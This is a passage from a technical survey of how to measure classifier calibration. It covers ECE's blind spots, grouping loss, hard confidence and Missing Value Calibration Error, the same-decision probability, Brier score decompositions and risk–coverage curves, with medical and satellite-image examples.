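In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) measured calibration loss, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, on clean ImageNet photographs and on copies with the strongest level of artificial snow. ConvNeXt Large's accuracy fell from 84.1% on clean photographs to 43.8% on snowy ones, but its calibration loss also fell, from 0.015 to 0.002. These losses correspond to typical gaps of about 12 and 4 percentage points. Of the 27 networks they tested, only the two versions of ConvNeXt had a lower calibration loss on snowy images than on clean ones. The newer networks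 that Hekler and colleagues tested followed the same pattern.

The same problem arises when comparing methods at a single level of corruption. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied methods that keep adjusting a network as unlabelled test images arrive. They tested a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity and applied their own recalibration method to each adapted version. The version adapted with EATA had an ECE of 5.6% and classified 19.4% of the images correctly, while the one adapted with SAR had an ECE of 6.6% and classified 55.8% correctly. Someone choosing by ECE would therefore pick EATA, despite its much lower accuracy.

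Reporting accuracy next to ECE is enough to catch this failure. Reporting the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy at each severity also helps. In the table above, this difference rises from −0.10 to 0 to +0.10, which shows a steady drift towards overconfidence.

### Different probabilities behind one confidence

Splitting the table into complete and incomplete inputs exposed an error because we already knew which groups to compare. Other groups that no one has thought to separate may differ just as much. Grouping loss measures all of this variation, whatever its source.

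Let S be the confidence of a prediction and Q the true probability that the prediction is right, given everything in the input. Let C be the average of Q over all inputs with the same confidence, which is the accuracy a reliability diagram would show with unlimited data. The expected Brier score, in the halved form and with "right" or "wrong" as the outcome, is then the sum of three averages:

average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

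The first term is calibration loss, the second is grouping loss, and the third is irreducible loss, which remains even if the classifier reports the true probabilities. Log loss has an equivalent decomposition.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns a group of people a probability of 0.6, and 60% of them do have cancer. But the group could contain two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. Calibration loss is then 0, grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and irreducible loss is half of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. If everyone's risk were 0.6, the Brier score would also be 0.24, but all of it would be irreducible. The Brier score alone therefore doesn't show whether the predictions could be improved.

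Good accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss either. Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.70 for a set of inputs, but the true probability of the predicted class is 0.55 for half of them and 0.85 for the other half. It always picks the more likely class, so no other classifier could be more accurate, and it is perfectly calibrated because the true probabilities average 0.70. Yet its confidence is off by 0.15 for every input. The same thing happened in the simulation by Muller and colleagues, where SAEM had no measurable miscalibration but its probabilities were off by 0.12 on average.

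In the split table, the difference between complete and incomplete inputs contributes

0.2 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.11² + 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.009

to grouping loss, more than four times the calibration loss of 0.002. This assumes that the classifier can tell which inputs are incomplete. If a program fills the gaps with realistic values and keeps no record, no classifier can tell, and the 0.009 belongs to irreducible loss. Adding a mask indicator turns it into grouping loss, which a better classifier can remove.

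### Estimating grouping loss

Nobody can observe Q for a single input, but we can estimate its average over a region of similar inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this to find a lower bound on grouping loss:

1. Divide the test set into two halves, and sort the predictions in each half into 15 bins by confidence.
2. In each bin, use the first half to fit a decision tree that divides the inputs into regions with different accuracies. The tree works on the network's internal representation of each input, taken just before the final layer.
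3. Measure the accuracy in each region on the second half, which the tree hasn't seen.
4. Compute how much the regions' accuracies vary around the accuracy of the whole bin.
5. Subtract the variation that sampling error and the width of the bins would produce on their own.

The result is a lower bound because the true probabilities can also vary within a region. For a bin of n predictions with accuracy c, whose region j holds nⱼ predictions with accuracy μⱼ, the estimate before correcting for bin width is

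Σ (nⱼ/n)(μⱼ − c)² − [Σ (nⱼ/n) · μⱼ(1 − μⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − c(1 − c)/(n − 1)]

If the two regions are complete and incomplete inputs, the first sum for the middle bin of the split table is 0.0121 and the correction is 0.0006, so the estimate is 0.0115. The correction would be much larger with fewer predictions per region.

The adjustment for bin width is needed because a bin mixes inputs with slightly different confidences, and their accuracies usually differ too. Wide bins therefore make grouping loss look larger and calibration loss look smaller. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected lower bound came close to the true value when there were enough regions, but the uncorrected sum was far too high.

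The paper applied this method to image networks and to BART, a language model used to predict whether a question was about a given topic. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The last column shows the lower bound after isotonic recalibration, which reduced calibration loss to 0.000 in every row.

| Model | Test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | After recalibration |
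|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet, clean | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-C, snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16 | ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| BART | Topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
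| BART | New topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Grouping loss was small or undetectable on clean ImageNet photographs and familiar topics, but substantial on unfamiliar data. On ImageNet-R, the recalibrated ConvNeXt Large has a calibration loss that rounds to 0.000. But its grouping loss is at least 0.060, so its confidences typically differ from the true probabilities by 24 percentage points or more.

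Grouping loss can also reverse a comparison between two models. On ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt Tiny had a much lower calibration loss than ViT B-16. After recalibration the two were equally well calibrated, but ConvNeXt Tiny had nearly twice the estimated grouping loss.

When each photograph had one of 19 corruptions chosen at random, the bound on grouping loss for ConvNeXt Large was 0.016, about half its value for snow alone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that one corruption makes the network overconfident on images where another makes it underconfident, so the differences partly cancel within each region. A mixed set of corruptions may therefore hide grouping loss as well as miscalibration.

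Recalibration can't lower grouping loss. That requires a classifier that makes better use of its input. If recalibration maps each confidence to a different new one, the same inputs stay grouped together and grouping loss doesn't change. If it maps several confidences to one, grouping loss can rise. In the extreme case, replacing all 1,000 confidences in the split table with the mean, 0.795, would reduce calibration loss to 0 but increase the known part of grouping loss from 0.009 to 0.023.

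The estimator's main weakness is that it gives no upper bound on grouping loss, so a value near zero may mean that the tree failed to find the right regions. It also needs a lot of labelled data. With 300 records missing a blood test and 15 bins, each bin would have about 10 records for fitting a tree and 10 for testing it. The networks in the table date from 2022 or earlier, so grouping loss in current networks could be quite different.

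### Errors in the other classes

ECE normally uses only the confidence, so it ignores how a classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In the earlier chest X-ray example, ECE is 0 although bacterial pneumonia is three times as common as the classifier predicts. Missing inputs can cause such errors, for example when a missing blood test would have helped distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia.

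A doctor who considers antibiotics only when the probability of bacterial pneumonia exceeds 20% would consider them for none of the 100 patients and miss all 30 cases.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* proves that, for a broad family of error measures that includes squared error, the top-label calibration error is a lower bound on the calibration error of the full set of probabilities. In the X-ray example, the lower bound is 0, while the full squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A high top-label error therefore proves that the probabilities are miscalibrated, but they can also be miscalibrated when it is low. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) finds that most calibration errors in use are lower bounds of this kind.

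With many classes, it is usually better to draw a separate two-class reliability diagram for each class that affects decisions. The diagram for bacterial pneumonia would show an observed frequency of 0.3 at a reported probability of 0.1.

### Calibration error among correct predictions

Some analyses compute ECE on only a subset of predictions, which changes what it measures. To study calibration independently of accuracy, Nam and colleagues computed ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions. When they tested the adaptation method TENT on CIFAR-10-C, both values rose as the corruptions became more severe.

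Among correct predictions, accuracy is 1 in every bin by definition. The formula then becomes

ECE (correct) = Σ (n_B / n) · |1 − conf(B)| = 1 − mean confidence

Among incorrect predictions, accuracy is 0 in every bin, so ECE equals the mean confidence regardless of the number of bins. The two curves therefore show that the network became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong, but they don't measure calibration.

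A perfectly calibrated classifier can produce the same pattern. Suppose that on clean images, half of its predictions have confidence 1 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. On noisy images, every prediction has confidence 0.7 and 70% are right.

| Images | Accuracy | ECE, all | ECE, correct only | ECE, incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
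| Noisy | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both separate values rise, although the classifier is perfectly calibrated in both conditions. They would be zero only if its confidence were 1 whenever it is right and 0 whenever it is wrong, which would require access to the correct labels.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a similar mistake with rain forecasts. An algorithm forecasts the weather for ten days a year from now, giving city A an 80% chance of rain each day and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast chance of rain was much higher for her city's sunny days than for B's. But nobody could have known in advance which of A's days would be sunny, so it makes no sense to expect accurate forecasts for those days alone.

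Splitting by missingness pattern or corruption type is different, because these are properties of the input that don't depend on whether the prediction turns out to be right. If we know the accuracy a, we can also combine the two separate values to recover the overall difference between mean confidence and accuracy:

mean confidence − accuracy = (1 − a) · ECE (incorrect) − a · ECE (correct)

For the noisy images above, this is 0.3 × 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.

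Nam and colleagues have better evidence that adaptation harms calibration. When TENT adapted a network to images with one fixed type of noise, ordinary ECE tripled over the test, and the reliability diagrams showed increasing overconfidence. They also tested a network without adaptation on images with 15 types of corruption. ECE was about 20% for both the first and last 1,000 images, but the reliability diagrams differed markedly, so the same correction is unlikely to suit both.

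### Why ECE can improve when the predictions don't

Unlike a proper scoring rule, ECE on a finite test set can give a better expected score to a predictor that doesn't report the true probabilities than to one that does. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example where people's true probabilities of an outcome are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A predictor that reports 0.5 for everyone then has a lower expected ECE than one that reports each person's true probability.

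If ECE compares outcomes only among people who received exactly the same probability, the first predictor has a very high ECE because no two of its predictions are equal. Each "observed frequency" is then a single outcome, 0 or 1, so every gap is at least 1/3 and the average is about 0.48. With 1,000 people, the predictor that always reports 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.013. Even one that always reports 0.51, which is miscalibrated, has an expected ECE of only about 0.015.

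The effect is smaller with 15 bins, but it doesn't disappear. In the earlier table for a perfectly calibrated classifier, 300 predictions near 0.8 had an expected ECE of 0.071 when spread over 15 bins and 0.018 when all in one bin. Rounding every confidence to the same number would therefore cut the measured error by about three quarters, but it would also remove any information in the differences between the confidences.

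Hartline and colleagues prove that, for every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all the predictions with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes are. For binned ECE, this is the earlier result about merging bins. A developer who compares many versions of a network by ECE may therefore choose the one whose confidences vary least.

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected value, at least approximately, by reporting the true probabilities. They found that existing measures were far from truthful for forecasts made one after another, and proposed one that is truthful up to a constant factor. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) constructs other approximately truthful measures by subtracting an allowance for sampling error.

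For a fixed test set, Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful. Averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) picks a threshold q at random between 0 and 1, divides the predictions into those below q and those at or above it, and computes

(1/n²) · [(sum of p̂ᵢ − yᵢ below q)² + (sum of p̂ᵢ − yᵢ at or above q)²]

ATB is the average of this over all thresholds. Unlike squared ECE, it doesn't divide by the size of each bin. For calibrated predictions near p, each bin adds about p(1 − p)/n to squared ECE by chance alone, so 15 bins add 15 times as much as one. In ATB, the contributions from chance always add up to p(1 − p)/n, however the predictions are divided, so a predictor can't lower its expected score by making its predictions more alike.

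But ATB barely penalises uninformative predictions. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, always reporting 0.5 raises the expected ATB by only about 4%, and both values approach zero as the test set grows. Any measure of calibration alone has this limitation, because it must approach zero for every calibrated predictor, including one that reports the same frequency for everyone.

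## Can a confidence score say whether the missing values would change the prediction?

A doctor who could still order a missing blood test wants to know whether the result would change the prediction. Calibration doesn't answer that, because it only concerns how often predictions are right. *Missing Value Uncertainty* (Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of confidence. Soft confidence is the ordinary kind, the probability that the prediction is right. Hard confidence is the probability that the prediction would stay the same if the missing values were known.

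Suppose two patients lack the same test. For patient A, every possible result would leave the probability of disease at 0.6. For patient B, the result would change it to 0.95 or 0.25, with equal chances:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft confidence now | 0.60 | (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.60 |
| Hard confidence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average soft confidence after the test | 0.60 | (0.95 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.85 |

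The test can't help patient A, but for patient B it would reverse the prediction half the time.

To define both quantities in general, let Φ be the vector of class probabilities that the classifier would report for the complete input. Φ is random because the missing values are unknown. Then

soft confidence = max over k of E[Φₖ]

hard confidence = max over k of P(class k has the largest probability in Φ)

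Soft confidence depends only on the average of Φ, while hard confidence also depends on how much Φ varies.

With two classes, soft confidence sets a lower bound on how likely the prediction is to stay the same once the missing values are known. Let s be the soft confidence and q the probability that the prediction stays the same. The predicted class has a probability of at most 1 when the prediction stays the same and at most 0.5 when it changes, so s ≤ q + 0.5(1 − q), which gives q ≥ 2s − 1. A prediction with a soft confidence of 0.95 therefore stays the same at least 90% of the time, while at 0.6 the lower bound is only 20%.

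### The same-decision probability

Burnett and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that formalised this uncertainty to help people decide whether to collect missing values. They overlook the same-decision probability, which Darwiche and Choi introduced in 2010 for Bayesian networks, models that represent the dependencies between variables as a graph. Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give a compact formula:

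same-decision probability = Σ 1(decision with x = current decision) · P(x | X_obs)

The sum runs over every possible set of missing values x. If the result is high, one can stop collecting data and act.

*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) describes an intrusion detector with two weak sensors and two strong ones. The detector raises an alarm if the probability of an intrusion is at least 0.55. When both weak sensors report an intrusion, the probability is 0.60, but there is only a 53% chance that the detector would still raise the alarm after reading the other two. When both strong sensors report an intrusion, the probability is 0.74, and the weak sensors can't reverse the decision.

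A higher probability doesn't always mean a more stable decision. In another version of the network, with a threshold of 0.5, a decision based on a probability of 0.775 has a same-decision probability of 0.781. With different sensor reliabilities, a decision based on a probability of 0.599 has a same-decision probability of 1. In *Value of Information Based on Decision Robustness*, Chen, Choi and Darwiche use the same idea to choose which values to collect, preferring those that would make the decision unlikely to change again.

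Hard confidence and the same-decision probability can differ. Suppose a missing test result would give a disease probability of 0.45 for 60% of patients like this one and 0.95 for the other 40%. The average is 0.65, so the classifier currently predicts "disease". With the result known, it would predict "no disease" for 60% of these patients, so the hard confidence is 0.6. It would still predict "disease" for only 40%, so the same-decision probability is 0.4, which is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to order the test.

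The same-decision probability is very hard to compute exactly. The algorithm by Chen and colleagues handles artificial networks of up to 100 variables, but even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. Burnett and colleagues' main contribution is estimating a similar quantity for neural networks and testing the estimates.

### Missing Value Calibration Error

To find out whether hard confidences are accurate, one has to know what the missing values were. Burnett and colleagues therefore start with complete inputs and hide parts of them:

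1. Run the classifier on each complete input and record the predicted class.
2. Hide part of the input, and record the new predicted class and the hard confidence.
3. Put the masked inputs into bins by hard confidence.
4. In each bin, compute the mean hard confidence and the consistency, which is the share of inputs whose predicted class is the same with and without the mask.
5. Average the absolute gaps between the two, weighting each bin by its number of inputs.

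The result is the Missing Value Calibration Error (MVCE):

MVCE = Σ (n_B / n) · |consistency(B) − mean hard confidence(B)|

If 200 masked scans have a hard confidence of 0.9 and 150 of them keep their predicted class, their consistency is 0.75 and the bin's gap is 0.15. The formula is the same as for ECE, but with consistency in place of accuracy, so it has the same problems with binning and small samples.

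The predicted class in step 2 is the class with the highest average probability, which people would normally act on. In the example where hard confidence is 0.6 but the prediction stays the same 40% of the time, even a perfect estimate of hard confidence would therefore have a gap of 0.2.

### Three ways to estimate hard confidence

Burnett and colleagues mostly describe the uncertainty about Φ with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over vectors of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter αₖ for each class k. The average probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the vectors vary less when that sum is larger. A program draws 1,000 vectors from the distribution and counts how often each class has the largest probability.

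The simplest estimator is mean imputation. It fills the hidden part with the average training image, runs the classifier once, and assumes a fixed amount of variance around the output. One option is zero variance, which makes the hard confidence always 1. Another is half the largest variance possible for that output. Neither depends on which pixels are missing, so a filled image gets the same hard confidence as a complete image with identical pixels.

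The second estimator uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to fill in the hidden part of the image in different plausible ways. It then runs the classifier on each completed image and fits a Dirichlet distribution to the results.

The third, Direct Missing Value (DMV), avoids generating images. It first trains an ordinary classifier on complete images. A second network then receives a masked image, along with a record of which pixels are missing, and outputs the parameters α. Training minimises

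loss = −log(density of Φ under the Dirichlet distribution with parameters α)

where Φ is the first classifier's output for the complete image. The second network thus learns which outputs are likely once the hidden part is visible, and at prediction time it needs to run only once.

They prove that this approach recovers the true distribution of Φ if the first classifier is ideal and the second can output any distribution. A Dirichlet distribution can't match every possible distribution. For patient B, the Dirichlet that minimises the average loss gives a hard confidence of about 0.65, though the true value is 0.5, and more training data wouldn't correct this.

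### Half-hidden faces

Burnett and colleagues compared the three estimators on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In one task, the classifier had to tell whether a person was smiling with either the top or the bottom half of the image hidden. On complete images, accuracy was about 92% to 93%. The first two columns of results average over the two masks, and the next two are for the bottom half alone, which usually includes the mouth:

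| Method | Accuracy | MVCE | Accuracy, bottom hidden | MVCE, bottom hidden | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation, zero variance | 70.5% | 0.263 | 49.9% | 0.482 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion, 3 completions | 85.6% | 0.056 | 79.5% | 0.096 | 547 |
| Diffusion, 30 completions | 86.4% | 0.016 | 81.0% | 0.020 | 5,465 |
| DMV | 77.1% | 0.071 | 61.4% | 0.106 | 0.9 |

With zero variance, every hard confidence is 1, so the MVCE is the share of predictions that changed. Hiding the bottom half changed 48% of predictions.

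Thirty diffusion samples gave the best results but took 91 minutes per image. Generating all the samples for the experiments took several months. DMV was about 6,000 times faster, but its accuracy was 61.4% when the bottom half of the face was hidden, compared with 81.0% for diffusion. The top half of a face therefore contains evidence of a smile that DMV did not use.

For recognising smiling, DMV's MVCE was more than four times that of the diffusion approach with 30 samples, so Burnett and colleagues' description of the two as comparable fits this task poorly. It fits the other two tasks, recognising blond hair and eyeglasses, much better, particularly after recalibration.

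They recalibrate by multiplying every α by one constant, chosen to minimise MVCE on validation images. This changes the variance but not the average, so the predicted class stays the same. For blond hair, it reduced DMV's MVCE from 0.029 to 0.006, about the same as for 30 diffusion samples. For smiling with the bottom half hidden, MVCE rose from 0.106 to 0.111. They used the same constant for both masks, which probably needed different ones, just as different missingness patterns can need different temperatures.

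DMV doesn't always beat simpler rules. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each of an image's 16 patches had a 50% chance of being hidden. An ordinary network trained on masked digits, combined with the half-maximum variance, had an MVCE of 0.003, compared with 0.035 for DMV after recalibration. The masks rarely changed that network's predictions, so a simple rule was enough. On CIFAR-10, where predictions changed more often, DMV did better, with an MVCE of 0.046 compared with 0.074 for the best fixed-variance rule.

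### When different parts go missing

An estimate of hard confidence also depends on the missingness mechanism. Burnett and colleagues tested this with images of unit positions in the strategy game StarCraft II. The network had to identify which of five maps the image showed and whether it came from the start or the end of a game. They trained three DMV networks, one with randomly hidden patches, one with patches containing units more likely to be hidden, and one with empty patches more likely to be hidden. They then tested each network under all three conditions. The table gives MVCE, with accuracy in brackets:

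| Patches hidden in training | Test: random | Test: mostly occupied | Test: mostly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.020 (79.8%) | 0.086 (75.1%) | 0.009 (78.9%) |
| Mostly occupied | 0.041 (76.5%) | 0.053 (76.2%) | 0.026 (76.5%) |
| Mostly empty | 0.041 (79.3%) | 0.136 (71.4%) | 0.010 (80.2%) |

The worst result came from the network trained mostly with empty patches missing and tested with occupied ones missing. Its MVCE was more than twice that of the network trained for the test condition.

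They recommend training with random masks when the mechanism is unknown, because this gave the best average performance. But its average MVCE was only slightly lower, at 0.038 compared with 0.040 for training on mostly occupied patches. The network trained on mostly occupied patches never had an MVCE above 0.053, so someone worried about the worst case might prefer it, even though its average accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

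### What a low MVCE can hide

MVCE and DMV training both require complete inputs, but in many hospitals no patient has had every test. Even where complete records exist, hiding a test result at random doesn't reproduce a doctor's reasons for not ordering the test.

MVCE also doesn't depend on the true labels. A classifier that predicts "not smiling" for every photograph with a confidence of 1 has an MVCE of zero, because its prediction never changes.

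A method can also get a low MVCE by always reporting low confidence, as Burnett and colleagues acknowledge. When the bottom half of the face was hidden, mean imputation kept the same predicted class for 52% of photographs. If it had reported a hard confidence of 0.52 for every photograph, its MVCE would have been close to zero, but its accuracy would still have been 49.9%.

They also recommend reporting accuracy and ECE, which would expose that case but not every other. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network trained on masked images was 74.7% accurate, and about 84% of its predictions were unchanged by the missing values. Reporting a hard confidence of 0.84 for every image, much like mean replacement, would bring its MVCE close to zero without affecting its accuracy or ECE, though a histogram would again reveal the problem.

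Even a correct hard confidence doesn't show how much a new value would help. Suppose a test would change patient C's probability of disease to 0.51 or 0.49, with equal chances. The hard confidence is 0.5, the same as for patient B, but the average soft confidence after the test would be only 0.51.

Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, consider a disease that affects 0.1% of people. Before any test, the prediction "healthy" has a soft confidence of 0.999. A relevant but uncertain test result could lower this to around 0.5, although the doctor now knows more. A rule that keeps testing until confidence is high would therefore stop before the first test, however harmful a missed diagnosis would be.

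Hard confidence is misleading in the same way. Even with a perfect test, the prediction would stay "healthy" for 99.9% of people, so hard confidence is 0.999, but the other 0.1% are the ones who need treatment. Burnett and colleagues outline a version that multiplies each class's probability by the harm of missing that class before choosing the largest. Suppose missing the disease is 2,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. The person is then treated as ill, because 2,000 × 0.001 is greater than 0.999. A perfect test would reverse that decision for 999 people in 1,000, so the same-decision probability is 0.001, a clear reason to test. But the harm-weighted hard confidence is still 0.999, because it measures how often the most common result would occur, and that result is "healthy".

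## Which other measurements show what calibration error leaves out?

A classifier that reports the base rate for every input has a calibration error of zero, but the Brier score penalises it for being uninformative. Splitting the score into parts shows how large that penalty is.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a patient having a disease. Suppose nⱼ of n predictions report the probability zⱼ, and the event happens in a share oⱼ of those cases. Within this group, the average squared error (the Brier score in its halved form) is

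oⱼ(1 − zⱼ)² + (1 − oⱼ)zⱼ² = (zⱼ − oⱼ)² + oⱼ(1 − oⱼ)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap, and the second is the variance of the outcomes within the group. If ō is the event's overall frequency, the variance of all the outcomes is ō(1 − ō). It equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. Averaging over the groups therefore gives

Brier score = Σ (nⱼ/n)(zⱼ − oⱼ)² − Σ (nⱼ/n)(oⱼ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

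The three terms are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination lowers the score, and it is large if the event is much more common in some groups than in others. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is overall. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are ill, and three classifiers estimate each patient's risk:

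| Reported probability | True frequency | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 for half, 0.1 for half | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.3 for half | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The first two classifiers are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell patients apart. The third has an ECE of 0.20 but a better Brier score than the first. It is easy to repair, because subtracting 0.2 from each of its probabilities turns it into the second.

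Discrimination can be low because the inputs lack information or because the classifier doesn't use it, and the score alone doesn't show which. In the table that separated complete from incomplete inputs, where the event is a correct prediction, discrimination is 0.014. It would rise to 0.023 if the classifier reported its true accuracy for each kind of input. The difference of 0.009 is the grouping loss, which this decomposition reveals only if someone separates the two kinds of input.

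Another drawback of using "the prediction is right" as the event is that severe corruption can improve the score while ruining the predictions. For a classifier with accuracy a, the uncertainty is a(1 − a), which is 0.09 at both 90% and 10% accuracy. A classifier that is right 10% of the time and always reports 0.10 therefore gets the same score as one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.90. The Brier score over all classes avoids this because its uncertainty depends only on the class frequencies.

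### The CORP version

Murphy's formula needs several predictions with the same probability. If every predicted probability is different, each group contains a single outcome, and the miscalibration term equals the whole Brier score. Binning the predictions avoids this problem, but the terms then depend on the bins and no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the isotonic fit from their CORP diagram instead. They compute the score three times: S for the original predictions, S_fit after replacing each one with its fitted value, and S_base for always reporting the overall frequency. Then

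miscalibration = S − S_fit

discrimination = S_base − S_fit

uncertainty = S_base

For the eight predictions that illustrated the CORP algorithm, the three scores are 0.281, 0.167 and 0.250. Miscalibration is therefore 0.115 and discrimination is 0.083. With so few predictions, much of this could be due to chance. Like ECE, CORP miscalibration is never negative, so it is positive on average even for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

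They prove that the terms always add up exactly and that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, for any proper scoring rule. These guarantees can fail with other recalibration methods. Here are three of the forecasts for Niamey, where uncertainty is 0.244:

| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's system | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
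| The same, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model based on past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The last two are almost equally well calibrated, but the statistical model separates wet days from dry ones nearly twice as well. The European Centre's system scores worse than a forecast that always gives the overall frequency of rain, yet it discriminates better than its corrected version. With only 92 days of data, these differences are uncertain.

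### Calibration errors built from proper scores

In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner extend the idea to whole vectors of probabilities. Suppose a classifier reports the vector p for a group of inputs whose true class frequencies are q. Its expected score is worse than if it had reported q. Averaging this difference over all groups gives a proper calibration error. For the Brier score, the difference is the squared distance between p and q. For log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same formula as for missingness bias.

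In the chest X-ray example, where ECE is zero, the Brier version is 0.08, as calculated earlier, and the log-loss version is 0.22. Both versions are zero only for a fully calibrated classifier. Gruber and Buettner also prove that with ten classes, ECE and classwise error can both be zero while the square root of the Brier version is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41.

A proper calibration error has no unbiased estimator in general, but we can measure how much recalibration changes it. Recalibration that never merges different outputs keeps the groups the same, so the whole change in the score is a change in calibration error. Temperature scaling meets this condition. In the experiment on mean replacement, it lowered the Vision Transformer's Brier score from 0.227 to 0.220, so the squared calibration error over all 1,000 classes fell by about 0.007. We can't measure the effect of mean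 replacement this way because it merges outputs.

Gruber and Buettner compared this approach with binned estimates. ECE's estimate of the improvement depended heavily on test set size, and some estimates from small test sets wrongly suggested that recalibration had made calibration worse. The estimate based on the Brier score stayed stable, but it measures only the change in calibration error. A Brier score of 0.220 shows only that the squared calibration error is at most 0.220, which is a very loose limit for a classifier that makes many mistakes.

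### Risk–coverage curves

People often use confidence to decide which predictions to check by hand. For that purpose, errors should have lower confidence than correct predictions, even if the confidence values are miscalibrated. A risk–coverage curve tests this by plotting the error rate among the most confident predictions (the risk) against the fraction of all predictions included (the coverage).

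For the same eight predictions, four of which are wrong:

| Predictions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Error rate if all errors came last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The area under the curve is the average error rate over all coverages, here 0.36. Even an ideal order has an area of 0.18, because keeping more than four predictions means accepting some errors. The excess area is the difference, also 0.18. The lower it is, the closer confidence comes to ranking all the errors last.

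The curve shows when confidence doesn't distinguish errors from correct predictions, as when mean replacement produces constant confidence. It can't detect miscalibration, because halving every confidence leaves their order, and therefore the curve, unchanged. It also doesn't show whether a missing value would change a doubtful prediction, which is what MVCE concerns.

Excess area is hard to compare between classifiers with different accuracies. If confidence is useless, the order is random and the area equals the error rate, 1 − a, where a is accuracy. The ideal area for a large test set is 1 − a + a · ln(a), so the excess is a · ln(1/a). This is 0.09 at 90% accuracy, peaks at 0.37 at 37% accuracy, and falls to 0.15 at 5%, because the order makes little difference to the area when nearly every prediction is wrong.

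### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared many of these measures on the same predictions. They studied geospatial foundation models, which are networks trained on large collections of satellite or aerial images for reuse in many tasks. They found that none of 152 papers about such models reported a calibration metric.

They tested 16 networks: eight geospatial models, seven trained on ordinary photographs, and one with random filters as a baseline. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a final layer on each of four classification datasets. They then degraded the test images with artificial cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur, at five severities. Cloud hides the ground, so it is partly a missing-input problem. The artificial cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and the whole image at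 severity 5.

| Images | Mean accuracy | ECE, geospatial | ECE, photographs | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.187 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.201 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.148 |

Nearly all the networks became overconfident. The geospatial models had a higher average ECE for every corruption and severity, although the two groups were equally good on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found that the geospatial models' internal representations changed less when an image was degraded, which may have kept their confidence high. This is only a correlation, and the two groups also differ in design, size and training method.

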